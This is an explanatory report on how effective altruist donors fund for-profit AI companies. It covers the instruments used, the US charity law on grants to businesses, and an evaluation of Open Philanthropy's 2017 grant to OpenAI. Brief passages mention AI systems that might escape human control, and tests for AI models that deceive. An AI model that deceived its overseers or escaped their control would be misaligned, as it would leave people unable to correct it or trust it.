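# Effective altruist funding of for-profit AI companies and its effect on long-term safety

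## Who funds for-profit AI companies out of concern for safety, and how?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to choose causes by how much good they expect each dollar or hour of work to do. Some members have long worried about advanced AI, because systems more capable than people might escape human control or give dangerous power to whoever runs them. Most of the money given because of this worry went to charities, universities and individual researchers, but some went to companies. Here, an effective altruist funder is a donor or grantmaker who has ties to the movement and chooses causes by estimated good done per dollar, whether or not they call themselves an effective altruist.

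Some of the companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Others are safety companies, whose main product is AI safety research, testing, monitoring or security. Someone who funds a frontier developer out of concern for safety helps pay to build a technology they think is dangerous, in the hope that this developer will build it more carefully than its rivals. Funding a safety company adds much less to that danger, but the funder has to consider whether customers will pay for the safety work that matters.

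### The funders

The largest donors in the field are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds grants that a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, researches and recommends. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its best-known grant to an AI developer is the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

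Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits evaluators and recommends grants for him to fund. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) puts the total so far at about $150 million for more than 300 projects. The rounds have grown from $2 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to nearly $35 million in 2025.

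The FTX Future Fund got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in 2022 and closed when FTX collapsed that November. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) promised at least $100 million in the first year and said that the fund could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The fund offered investments as well as grants, and funded companies on the same footing as nonprofits.

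Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, also makes grants and for-profit investments. Some of its work doesn't concern companies. In autumn 2026 it joined a call for proposals, worth around $10 million, on how countries other than the United States and China can help to make AI safe (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026).

Some small venture funds also have a safety theme. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. His background is in startup investing, not effective altruism, though the movement's website lists his fund among its opportunities as the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston assumes that AI development will speed up and asks whether it can do so safely. He offers founders weekly office hours and help finding customers and raising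 their next round. The grants aggregator Granted AI counts more than 25 companies in the fund's portfolio. At the standard investment of $100,000 each, that would total roughly $2.5 million, a small sum compared with SFF's.

A newer channel, Lightcone Commons, uses SFF's method but opens it to many donors at once. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), an evaluator in the first round, expected about $20 million in that round and more later from shareholders able to sell when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Companies may apply, but some donors can make only charitable grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, so a company's prospects depend partly on which donors take part in the round.

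### What "venture-style" giving means

Venture capitalists expect most of the young companies they back to fail and a very few to make up for all the losses. Some donors think the same way about the good their grants do. Suppose a donor makes twenty grants of $100,000. Fifteen achieve nothing, four do work worth about what they cost, and one does a hundred times as much good as those four put together. Nearly all of the good then comes from a single grant, and rejecting that applicant would have been a far bigger loss than the fifteen failures. A donor who believes in such odds makes many early bets, before there is much evidence, and leaves founders free to pursue their own ideas, since an outsider cannot tell in advance which odd idea will work.

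The Future Fund came close to this model. Beckstead and colleagues said they were "willing to make big bets" and ready to respect grantees' autonomy. They set no upper limit on applications and gave independent grantmakers budgets to spend at their own discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built a similar preference into its calculations, which tend to favour an applicant whom at least one evaluator is excited about over one whom every evaluator finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

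The comparison with venture capital is imperfect because an investor can lose at most the money invested. A donor's worst case also includes any harm the project does, and that harm can exceed the amount donated.

### The instruments

A funder can get money into a company in several ways, which differ in what the funder receives in return.

| Instrument | What the funder receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
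| Grant | No shares and no repayment, usually a report on the work | Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit |
| Non-dilutive grant | The same, but the recipient is a company, whose owners keep all their shares | An SFF grant to an incorporated startup |
| Convertible agreement | A right to shares later, on terms fixed now | The Safe AI Fund's $100,000 per startup |
| Share purchase | Part of the company at once, sometimes with a vote | Jaan Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic |
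| Program-related investment | Shares or a loan, where the main aim is charitable | A foundation lends to a maker of safety tests that banks have turned down |

"Dilution" means that existing owners hold a smaller fraction of a company after it issues new shares to an investor. A grant avoids this, so founders give up no ownership in return for the money. In US tax law, a "program-related investment" is one that a private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose and not for profit. The law limits how each instrument in the table can be used, as the next section explains.

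McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the Safe AI Fund invests $100,000 through a "simple agreement for future equity", or SAFE, with a $10 million cap. A SAFE is a convertible agreement under which the investor pays now and gets shares later, typically when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. The two sides therefore don't have to agree immediately on the value of a firm that may have only two people and a prototype.

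The cap is the highest company value at which the early money will convert. Granted AI lists it as a "post-money" cap, which means that the $10 million already includes the SAFE money. The fund's share is therefore at least

$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 per cent,

counted just before the new investors' shares come in and dilute everyone. If those investors value the company at $40 million, $100,000 at their price would buy only about a quarter of one per cent, and the cap lifts the fund to 1 per cent as its reward for coming early. If they value the company at only $5 million, the cap has no effect and the fund converts at the lower price, for about 2 per cent. If the company never sells shares and nobody buys it, the fund may end up with nothing.

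### Whose money it is

Several of the best-known cases of "effective altruist money" in AI companies were personal investments, not philanthropy in the legal sense. Tallinn is the clearest example, since SFF's grants are his charitable giving but his stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic were investments. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, writes that Tallinn invests through a firm called Metaplanet and is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, an SFF evaluator himself, enjoys the irony that wealth from building AI funds grants to reduce its dangers. Moskovitz also invested his own money in Anthropic, and the FTX stake in the company belonged to Bankman-Fried's businesses, not the Future Fund.

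A foundation has to justify its spending by a charitable purpose and cannot hand the gains to its donor, while a private investor may buy for any mixture of motives and keep the profit. When Tallinn or Moskovitz says that concern for safety led him to invest, outsiders have only his word and his later conduct as evidence. Adding a donor's share purchases to a foundation's grants gives a large total that mixes money given away with money that may come back many times over.

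### SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 round is an example of how a charitable funder handles companies. SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million of Tallinn's money. Half of that, $10–20 million, is for the main track. Two special tracks have $2–4 million each, one for AI and freedom and the other for using AI to empower people who have little power. Three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, also have $2–4 million each, so a fair part of the total is not for AI safety.

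To apply, a company must be incorporated and have a company bank account. SFF decides case by case whether to offer a non-dilutive grant or an investment. It can recommend nonprofits in any country except those considered adversarial to the United States, but its ordinary terms for companies cover only the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. It may fund a company elsewhere if the company accepts stricter commitments, for instance to open-source development, so that the spending satisfies US charity law and norms.

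Grants also require recipients, by default, to release all intellectual property openly. SFF makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, as with components designed to reveal tampering. This condition is a small burden for a charity but may be a larger one for a startup, since the code it has to publish could be what later investors would pay for.

"Speculators", people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve a small early grant, which usually arrives within a month and guarantees the applicant a place in the main evaluation. The full round takes six to eight months. For each applicant, each evaluator, or "recommender", draws up a function that expresses how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn sets similar functions for how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates the resulting grants, and the recommenders discuss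 and revise their evaluations. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could still adjust the amounts at the end.

SFF planned to announce the main recommendations in September 2026 and those of the theme rounds by the end of November. The total that companies will receive from the 2026 money is still unclear, and the 2025 round is the best available guide to the scale. SFF recommended $34.33 million that year, of which about $29 million went to AI work by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SFF does not mark which recipients are companies, but four have names that suggest they are: Ovelle Bio Corp. ($667,000), Ulyssean PBC ($186,000), Augur LLC ($160,000) and Seldon Labs, PBC ($53,000). They received recommendations for $1.07 million, or about 3 per cent of the total. The true share could well be higher, because "Inc." after a name can denote a charity or a business. Ovelle looks like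 a biotechnology firm, and at least two recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from its recommendation. Without Ovelle, the sum is $399,000. On these figures, SFF was open to funding companies in 2025 but gave nearly all its money to other recipients.

### Three terms for judging such funding

*Additionality* is the difference a funder's money makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a donor gives a testing company $500,000 that a commercial investor would have put in two months later, the donation only gets the company its money two months sooner. If nobody else would have paid, everything the company does with the money is due to the donation. When the Future Fund launched, a reader asked what it would add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects to spend it on. Beckstead conceded that the two funders had very similar worldviews,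 but hoped that open calls and independent grantmakers would start projects "that wouldn't have happened otherwise".

This question is harder to answer for companies, because ordinary investors are also looking for companies to fund. According to Lightcone Commons, investors want to be first because early money buys the most equity per dollar, whereas donors to nonprofits want to be last because the more others give, the more they have left for their own favourites. A promising company may therefore have several willing backers when a donor steps in.

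*Sign uncertainty* is doubt about whether an action does good or harm on balance, rather than about how much. A donor who expects a grant to do between one and ten units of good can safely go ahead. But if the donor thinks the grant is equally likely to do ten units of good or ten of harm, its expected value is zero, and doubling it only doubles both the possible good and the possible harm. The problem is most acute with frontier developers, because the same money pays for safety research and for more powerful models.

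*Mission drift* occurs when other aims, such as revenue, gradually replace an organisation's founding purpose. For example, a startup might set out to detect deception in AI models, then find that banks will pay well for a tool that keeps chatbots polite. After three years, most of its engineers might be working on the tool, even though no one decided to abandon the mission. Safety companies are especially prone to mission drift because their customers and donors may want different things.

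Supporters of funding companies argue that they can hire and grow faster than most charities, and that a safety product with paying customers can survive after donors lose interest. They also argue that a careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models and set a standard for its competitors. Owning shares may also give donors influence over the company and profits to give away. Critics answer that the money can speed up the race it is meant to make safer, that commercial investors would often have paid anyway, and that the need for revenue will eventually outweigh the founders' intentions. They add that a donor who owns part of a company has a reason to think well of it, and that money spent this way is unavailable for nonprofit work that no investor will finance.

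## What does charity law allow, and what can a donor ask for in return?

Donors who spend their own money can fund an AI company on almost any terms the company will accept. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or firm and gives most of it away. It has less freedom than those donors because whoever gave it the money normally took a tax deduction for doing so. US law lets a foundation fund a company only for a charitable purpose, and taxes the foundation if it fails to check how the company spends the money.

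Few foundations give much money to companies. Stanford Law School's *For-Profit Grant Funding Guidance* (2025) estimates that companies probably receive less than 5 per cent of foundation money each year. It cites a survey of 1,136 foundations that gave away $984 million in 2024. They gave $51 million to recipients other than ordinary US charities and put another $12 million into program-related investments. Together these were about 6 per cent of the total, but some of the $51 million may have gone to campaigning nonprofits or foreign charities. The 5 per cent estimate is rough because nearly a quarter of foundation grants went to recipients of unknown type.

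### The tests for a program-related investment

The IRS (Internal Revenue Service), the US tax authority, sets three tests for a program-related investment:

1. Its primary purpose is to advance the foundation's charitable aims.
2. Earning income or a capital gain is not a significant purpose.
3. Influencing legislation or election campaigns is not a purpose at all.

The foundation must also be able to show that it would not have invested without the charitable aim. If investors who care only about profit would probably have accepted the same terms, that counts against the foundation. A high return alone doesn't disqualify the investment.

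The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives examples of purchases that do and don't qualify as program-related investments. In one that qualifies, a foundation buys shares in a drug company that can develop a vaccine for a disease of poor countries, which commercial investors have avoided because the likely return is too low. The company agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford and to publish its research promptly, but may charge everyone else the market rate. In another, a foundation buys shares in a recycling business on the same terms as a few commercial investors, who had not put in enough to get the business going. But a foundation that buys $100,000 of ordinary shares and spends the dividends on charity does not qualify, because owning the shares does nothing for its cause.

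A company building a safety test that no customer will pay for is much like the vaccine maker. A frontier developer that can raise billions from commercial investors is a harder case, and a foundation would have to explain what its own investment adds to safety. The legal test depends on why the foundation invested, whereas additionality depends on what other funders would have done, so a foundation could have a sincere charitable motive and still make no difference.

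A testing company may well want a law that makes testing compulsory, so lobbying needs some care. The company can normally talk to legislators about laws that directly affect its business without jeopardizing the investment's status under charity law, but it has to pay for this with money other than the donor's investment.

An investment that passes the tests is exempt from a 10 per cent tax on investments that endanger a foundation's charitable purposes. It also counts towards the 5 per cent of net investment assets that the foundation must distribute each year. The foundation can instead buy shares with its endowment, usually to earn a market return. Stanford Law School calls this a "mission-related investment". The foundation must then show ordinary business prudence, which may be difficult with a two-person startup.

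### Expenditure responsibility

A foundation that makes a grant to a company must follow the tax code's "expenditure responsibility" procedure. IRS guidance counts loans and program-related investments as grants for this purpose, so a foundation that buys shares as a program-related investment must follow it too.

The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the steps for a foundation making a grant to a company. The foundation first looks into the history and experience of the company and its managers, in enough depth to give a reasonable person confidence that they will use the money properly. An officer of the company then signs a written commitment. While the grant lasts, the company reports every year on its spending and progress, and the foundation includes the main facts in its own annual return to the IRS.

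Failing to meet any of these requirements can make the whole grant a "taxable expenditure". In one ruling, the IRS held that a foundation had failed to comply because it left a grant off its return and corrected the mistake only after the deadline. In the *Mannheimer* case, the Tax Court ruled against a foundation whose paperwork lacked the required commitments.

A company must also keep the grant in a separate fund for charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations*. Those purposes include science and education, but testing products for public safety is not itself one of them. A foundation that pays for AI testing would therefore be wise to describe the work as scientific research with published results. Stanford Law School adds that companies may have to track the hours staff spend on the project, and that foundations usually refuse to pay a company's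 general running costs. Young companies often need money for those costs.

A foundation doesn't necessarily avoid the procedure by sending the money through a charity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* (1972), if a foundation earmarks a grant to a charity for a named company, the grant counts as one to the company unless the charity chooses the company independently.

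The procedure has strict requirements for paperwork but few for results. Under the regulation, a foundation is "not an insurer" of what its grantee does and may rely on the grantee's own records. If a company spends every dollar as agreed on a test for deceptive AI models, the foundation has met its legal duty even if the test misses most deception. Judging the quality of the work requires other methods, which fall under the question of how funders check safety commitments.

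### Private benefit and the limit on ownership

A company's owners gain something whenever someone else pays for its work. Charity law allows this if the private gain is incidental, which Stanford Law School defines as small compared with the charitable benefit. Whether it is small enough is a judgement, since there is no fixed percentage. In extreme cases a foundation can lose its tax exemption, as happened in the IRS's *Determination Letter 201451043* (2014), where the grants and property had served the foundation's own insiders. Separate rules against self-dealing also apply to deals with insiders.

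A further rule limits how much of a business a foundation may own. Congress introduced it in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a company by moving their shares into a foundation. According to the IRS, a foundation may generally hold 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. The insiders include its major donors, its managers and their families. If a donor personally owns 15 per cent of a company, the donor's foundation may hold only

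20 − 15 = 5 per cent.

The combined limit rises to 35 per cent if the foundation can show that outsiders control the company. A foundation may always hold up to 2 per cent, counting the holdings of certain related foundations.

A foundation that exceeds the limit is taxed heavily on the excess. Suppose this foundation owns 8 per cent of a company worth $100 million. The excess is 3 per cent, or $3 million, and the first tax is 10 per cent of that, or $300,000. If the foundation hasn't sold the excess by the deadline, the second tax is 200 per cent, or $6 million. When the excess comes from a gift of shares, the foundation has five years to sell, and the IRS can add five more for unusually large gifts. The limit also covers donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

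Program-related investments don't count towards the limit. A foundation could therefore own 30 per cent of a small safety company if it bought the shares mainly for a charitable purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation grants $2 million to a safety company to build a free tool for testing AI models, in four instalments of $500,000. The agreement must state this purpose. Under the IRS's *Terms of grants*, it must also commit the company to:

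- repay any money it doesn't use for the purpose
- send full annual reports on spending and progress
- keep records and open its books to the foundation at reasonable times
- spend none of the money on lobbying, elections or other activities that the foundation could not itself fund without being taxed.

After three instalments, the company has spent $1.2 million on the tool and $200,000 on a paid product for banks, and has $100,000 left. The $200,000 is a diversion, but spending more on computing and less on salaries than planned would not be, as long as both served the tool. According to the IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements*, the foundation must take all reasonable steps to recover the $200,000 or have the company restore it. It must also withhold the last $500,000 until the company promises not to divert money again and takes special precautions. If the foundation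 pays the last instalment without doing either, it may owe tax on $700,000. If it tries to get the $200,000 back but pays the last instalment too early, it may owe tax on only the $500,000.

Now suppose the company spends the full $2 million on the tool and releases it free, but starts charging two years later. The foundation no longer has to report the grant to the IRS, because that duty lasts only while some of the money remains unspent. Whether the company has broken its word depends on how the foundation described the grant's purpose in the agreement. If the purpose was "to build a testing tool", the company has done what it promised and can keep the revenue. If it was "to build a testing tool and keep it free for five years", charging after two years is a breach, and the foundation can demand its money back.

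An open-source licence gives more practical protection, because outsiders can keep using the released version whatever the company decides. But the company may still charge for a better version and stop updating the free one. Tests designed for one generation of AI models can soon be out of date, so a foundation that wants continued access should also ask for several years of updates. If the company might sell the tool outright, the agreement should bind the buyer to the same promises.

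If the foundation had bought $2 million of shares instead, it would share in any profits, and a windfall would not by itself end the investment's charitable status. As in the vaccine example, it could still require the company to give researchers free access while charging banks. If the company later abandoned the free tool and served only private interests, the investment might stop qualifying as charitable. The foundation would then have 30 days from learning of the change before the 10 per cent tax, here $200,000, could apply.

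### Money from outside a foundation

These taxes fall mainly on private foundations. A donor's limited liability company (LLC) is legally an ordinary business, so it can make grants to companies, buy any share of them and lobby, much as the donor could personally. But the donor gives up the tax deduction, because neither putting money into the LLC nor passing it on to a company counts as a charitable gift.

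Jaan Tallinn's grants to companies work similarly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends them, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) pays them. SFC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Tallinn is its main client. Before paying, SFC runs background checks, which can take one to three months. Afterwards, any reporting is between SFC and the company, and SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do.

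SFC's model award letter, *Grant Funding Award*, is much shorter than a foundation's agreement would be. The company promises to use the money only for the stated purpose unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing. The letter has a blank space for reports, marked "if any". The company also agrees to cover SFC's costs from any claim over the company's business, and not to transfer its rights in the grant. California law governs the letter.

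The standard terms don't require the company to repay the money, give SFC access to its books, keep the money in a separate account or refrain from lobbying. They give SFC no shares. They also contain no open-source clause, so SFC would have to write the Survival and Flourishing Fund's default open-source duty into the grant's purpose or a separate document. If a company misused the money, SFC could sue for breach of contract, but without a repayment clause it would have to prove what it was owed.

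This simplicity helps founders, who can read the letter in five minutes and don't need an accountant to track staff hours. But outsiders lose the public return that shows what a foundation gave and why, and the IRS loses the agreements, grantee reports and audits that a foundation must keep ready for inspection. A donor spending personal money can also ignore misuse, perhaps because pursuing it would be awkward, without risking the tax bill that a foundation might face.

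### What a funder can negotiate

Most of the protection beyond the legal minimum comes from the contract. Each term gives the funder something different to enforce.

| Term | What the funder can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones and instalments | Stop paying if the company misses a target | No hold after the last payment |
| Publication or open-source duty | Require the company to release the work | May not cover later versions |
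| Information rights | Demand reports and see the books | Reveals problems but doesn't stop them |
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings | No vote |
| Board seat | Vote on major decisions | Others can outvote one director, who also owes duties to the company |
| Repayment | Reclaim misused or unspent money | Worth little if the company has run out of cash |
| Right to convert the grant into shares | Claim shares when an agreed event occurs | The funder gains a financial interest |

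Instalments are probably the most useful of these for a small funder, because refusing to pay is much cheaper than suing. They work only if both sides can tell whether the company has reached a milestone. A milestone such as "Release version 1 under an open licence by June" is easy to check, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether the company has met one such as "make substantial progress on detecting deception".

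Funders' terms on intellectual property vary widely. By default, SFF calls for permissive software licences, which let anyone, including a competitor, build the code into a product and sell it. The large foundations that Stanford Law School describes leave companies more room to earn money. The Gates Foundation lets a company profit in rich countries if it supplies enough of its product, at an affordable price, to the people the foundation wants to help. The Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative requires free use for academic and non-commercial purposes. The Hewlett Foundation asks for open licences but will negotiate. For a safety company that needs customers, terms like the Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative's look more practical than full openness, because academics could examine the company's tests while AI developers paid to use them.

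Investors usually get better information than donors do. Under the IRS's *Terms of program-related investments*, a company must send the foundation the kind of financial report a commercial investor would expect, at least once a year. However, a foundation has a weaker claim to repayment when it buys shares than when it makes a grant, because the law limits what a company may pay its shareholders.

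### Grants that make founders richer

A non-dilutive grant leaves the founders with all their shares, and this can be worth far more to them than the grant itself. Suppose two founders own the whole of a company that needs $2 million. An investor offers the money at a value of $10 million, counting the new cash, and so would take

$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20 per cent.

A donor gives them the $2 million instead. If the company later sells for $50 million and has issued no other shares, the founders receive all $50 million, which is $10 million more than the $40 million they would have received with the investor. The donor may still be content if the safety work was worth $2 million and would not otherwise have happened. But if an investor was ready to fund the company, much of the grant's effect was to move wealth to the founders.

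The Long-Term Future Fund is an effective altruist fund that mostly makes small grants. Its payout report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. In the discussion of the *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader pointed out that someone working at a for-profit company might receive grant money up front and also own shares that the funded work makes more valuable. The reader asked how the fund made sure that the two together were not undue compensation. The reader didn't object to all such grants, but thought that a loan or a purchase of shares might sometimes be more suitable. A fund that considers only salary and costs when setting a grant will miss what the recipient gains through the shares.

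The problem is harder when the company doesn't exist yet. Scott Alexander, who runs a grants programme through his blog Astral Codex Ten, writes in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* that some research groups he funds as nonprofits later become companies. Those who fund them after that get shares, while his programme, which took the earlier risk, gets nothing, and he says this feels "kind of like we're being chumps". But he calls asking for shares in advance "legally dicey", because he sees no real way to write a contract for shares in a company that nobody has founded. He is also uneasy about relying on an informal promise that founders could get rich by breaking, and his programme has neither the time nor the lawyers to pursue them.

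Alexander is open to funding companies and counts some among his best past grants. His main doubt is whether his money would fund anything that other investors wouldn't. He thinks donors should be wary of companies that venture capitalists have rejected, unless a company falls short only on profit and its charitable value makes up the difference. Investing could make his programme pay for itself, but it would bring legal work and give the programme a reason to favour companies it has already invested in.

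A larger funder with lawyers could also ask the founders to sign a personal promise to offer it shares in any company that continues the work, or make part of a grant convertible into shares if a company later raises money above an agreed value. In the example above, a right to convert the whole $2 million on the investor's terms would give the funder the same 20 per cent and remove the founders' extra $10 million. The grant would then be dilutive, and a foundation would probably have to treat it as a program-related investment.

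## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI achieve?

OpenAI was a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy announced the grant in March 2017, and it added a for-profit arm only in 2019, while the grant was still running. Because the money went to a charity, the special rules for grants to companies did not apply.

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures lists the same terms in its record of the grant.

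The $30 million grant was very large for AI safety at the time. It was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). OpenAI's grant, also over three years, was eight times as large.

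### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a partnership

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support together with a board seat. It expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Open Philanthropy thought that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive within 20 years, and that the organisations that built it would then have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It saw two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were explicitly working towards such AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It hoped to use the grant to get close to one of them, so that it could encourage safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere and learn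 how the field worked.

Open Philanthropy also admitted that it could not plan well for events ten or more years away. A close relationship with a leading developer would be useful in many futures, while a research project might help in only one. As with other venture-style giving, it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for high-quality basic research and analysis of future policy problems.

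Open Philanthropy intended to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It listed the questions it would ask:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main questions about AI risk?

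These questions are a fair test because the funder chose them before it knew the results, but they are also lenient. Almost any director who visits a company every week will change his mind about something, so the grant could meet the first test without affecting OpenAI.

### Karnofsky's time on the board

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors listed at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020. He needed three other votes for a majority on the first board and four on the second.

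Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, about four and a half years after he joined. He cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a direct competitor. OpenAI didn't announce his departure at the time, and the exact date is still unknown. The grant's three years of funding had ended about a year and a half earlier.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber, who assumed Karnofsky's seat was permanent, thinks Karnofsky picked her to take it over. A reader replied under the timeline that the deal covered only three years, so Karnofsky could at most have recommended her. The grant page gives no term for the seat, but Karnofsky later described it as lasting "for a few years", which fits the reader's account better.

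If the reader is right, Open Philanthropy had no formal influence over OpenAI after 2021, including when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In that case, Toner made her own decision as a director when she helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and crediting or blaming the grant for it would be hard to justify.

The grant relied heavily on one person, and the grant page already disclosed that he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. A stronger agreement might have let Open Philanthropy nominate his successor for, say, ten years.

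### Did the partnership change what OpenAI did?

The most important governance decision in Karnofsky's time was the creation of the for-profit arm, which the nonprofit's board continued to control. That March, Altman assured Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". In a summary of the terms, investors were told to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Courthouse News reported both statements from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

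A director worried about safety might have wanted terms like these, and governance was part of Karnofsky's brief. But Altman had his own reasons to offer them, including the need to reassure donors like Musk. The public record doesn't show which terms, if any, Karnofsky asked for. The terms also proved less durable than they looked, since OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

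OpenAI did a good deal of alignment research in those years. One result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences are used to train it. Karnofsky had promised to push for such work, but he may not deserve the credit for it. OpenAI already employed Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on AI and were well placed to press for safety research whether or not he was on the board.

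More safety research would not necessarily have made OpenAI safer overall. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that much of OpenAI's commercial success grew out of projects that began as safety work. Her examples are human feedback, code generation and scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. Many of those worried about AI risk felt that OpenAI had turned their work against its purpose. If Karnofsky won more resources for such projects, he may have helped make the models easier to sell as well as to control.

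Later directors' accounts suggest that whatever Karnofsky achieved did not make oversight secure. In the same trial, according to Courthouse News, former board members and an employee said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes as it restructured. Hetzner (2024) reports that Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. If her account is accurate, it illustrates a basic limit of a board seat, which is that directors can oversee only what executives tell them about or what they find out themselves. But Toner served after Karnofsky, so her account is weak evidence of how well oversight worked between 2017 and 2021.

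No public evidence shows that the partnership caused any concrete change at OpenAI. Some defenders say it led to real improvements that they can't describe because of confidentiality. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check.

### Did OpenAI remain a leader?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came early. That was a good forecast. OpenAI was less than two years old and had no major product at the time, but it released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2026 it is still one of the leading frontier developers.

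Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but this alone does not make the grant a good one. OpenAI's success made a seat on its board more valuable. It also increased the harm the grant would have contributed to if OpenAI turned out to make AI more dangerous. Open Philanthropy lost its seat when Karnofsky left the board, before most of the growth in OpenAI's products and revenue.

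### Did the two stay aligned?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By the time of the grant, it knew of no clear disagreements, though it said new ones wouldn't be surprising.

The people the partnership depended on did not stay in agreement. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. In Hao's account, they disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei also thought Altman's lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft was dangerous in itself. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, and Amodei, one of those advisers, now ran a rival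 to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy never publicly declared a break with OpenAI, and Karnofsky continued to defend the company after he left its board. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked him about the claim that the grant had done harm. Karnofsky didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question "highly debatable". He agreed that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company he would expect in its place.

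He made a separate case for the grant itself, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's decisions "at a crucial early time". He said there had been benefits but named none. He spoke of Sam Bankman-Fried as an active donor, so the interview almost certainly took place before FTX collapsed in November 2022. We can therefore infer little from his defence about how he would judge the grant after ChatGPT set off a much faster race, or after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

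The grant page records no renewal and no findings from the planned three-year review. A simpler explanation for this than disappointment is that another $10 million a year would have earned much less goodwill than in 2017, because by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and Microsoft's backing.

### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The most serious criticism is that Open Philanthropy gave unrestricted money to an organisation whose main work was to advance AI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, so Open Philanthropy could realistically have limited the grant to that. But even a restricted grant can free up other money. If OpenAI already planned to spend $4 million a year on safety, a $4 million safety grant would let it spend its own $4 million on something else. To prevent this, Open Philanthropy would have had to require OpenAI to spend more on safety than it already planned.

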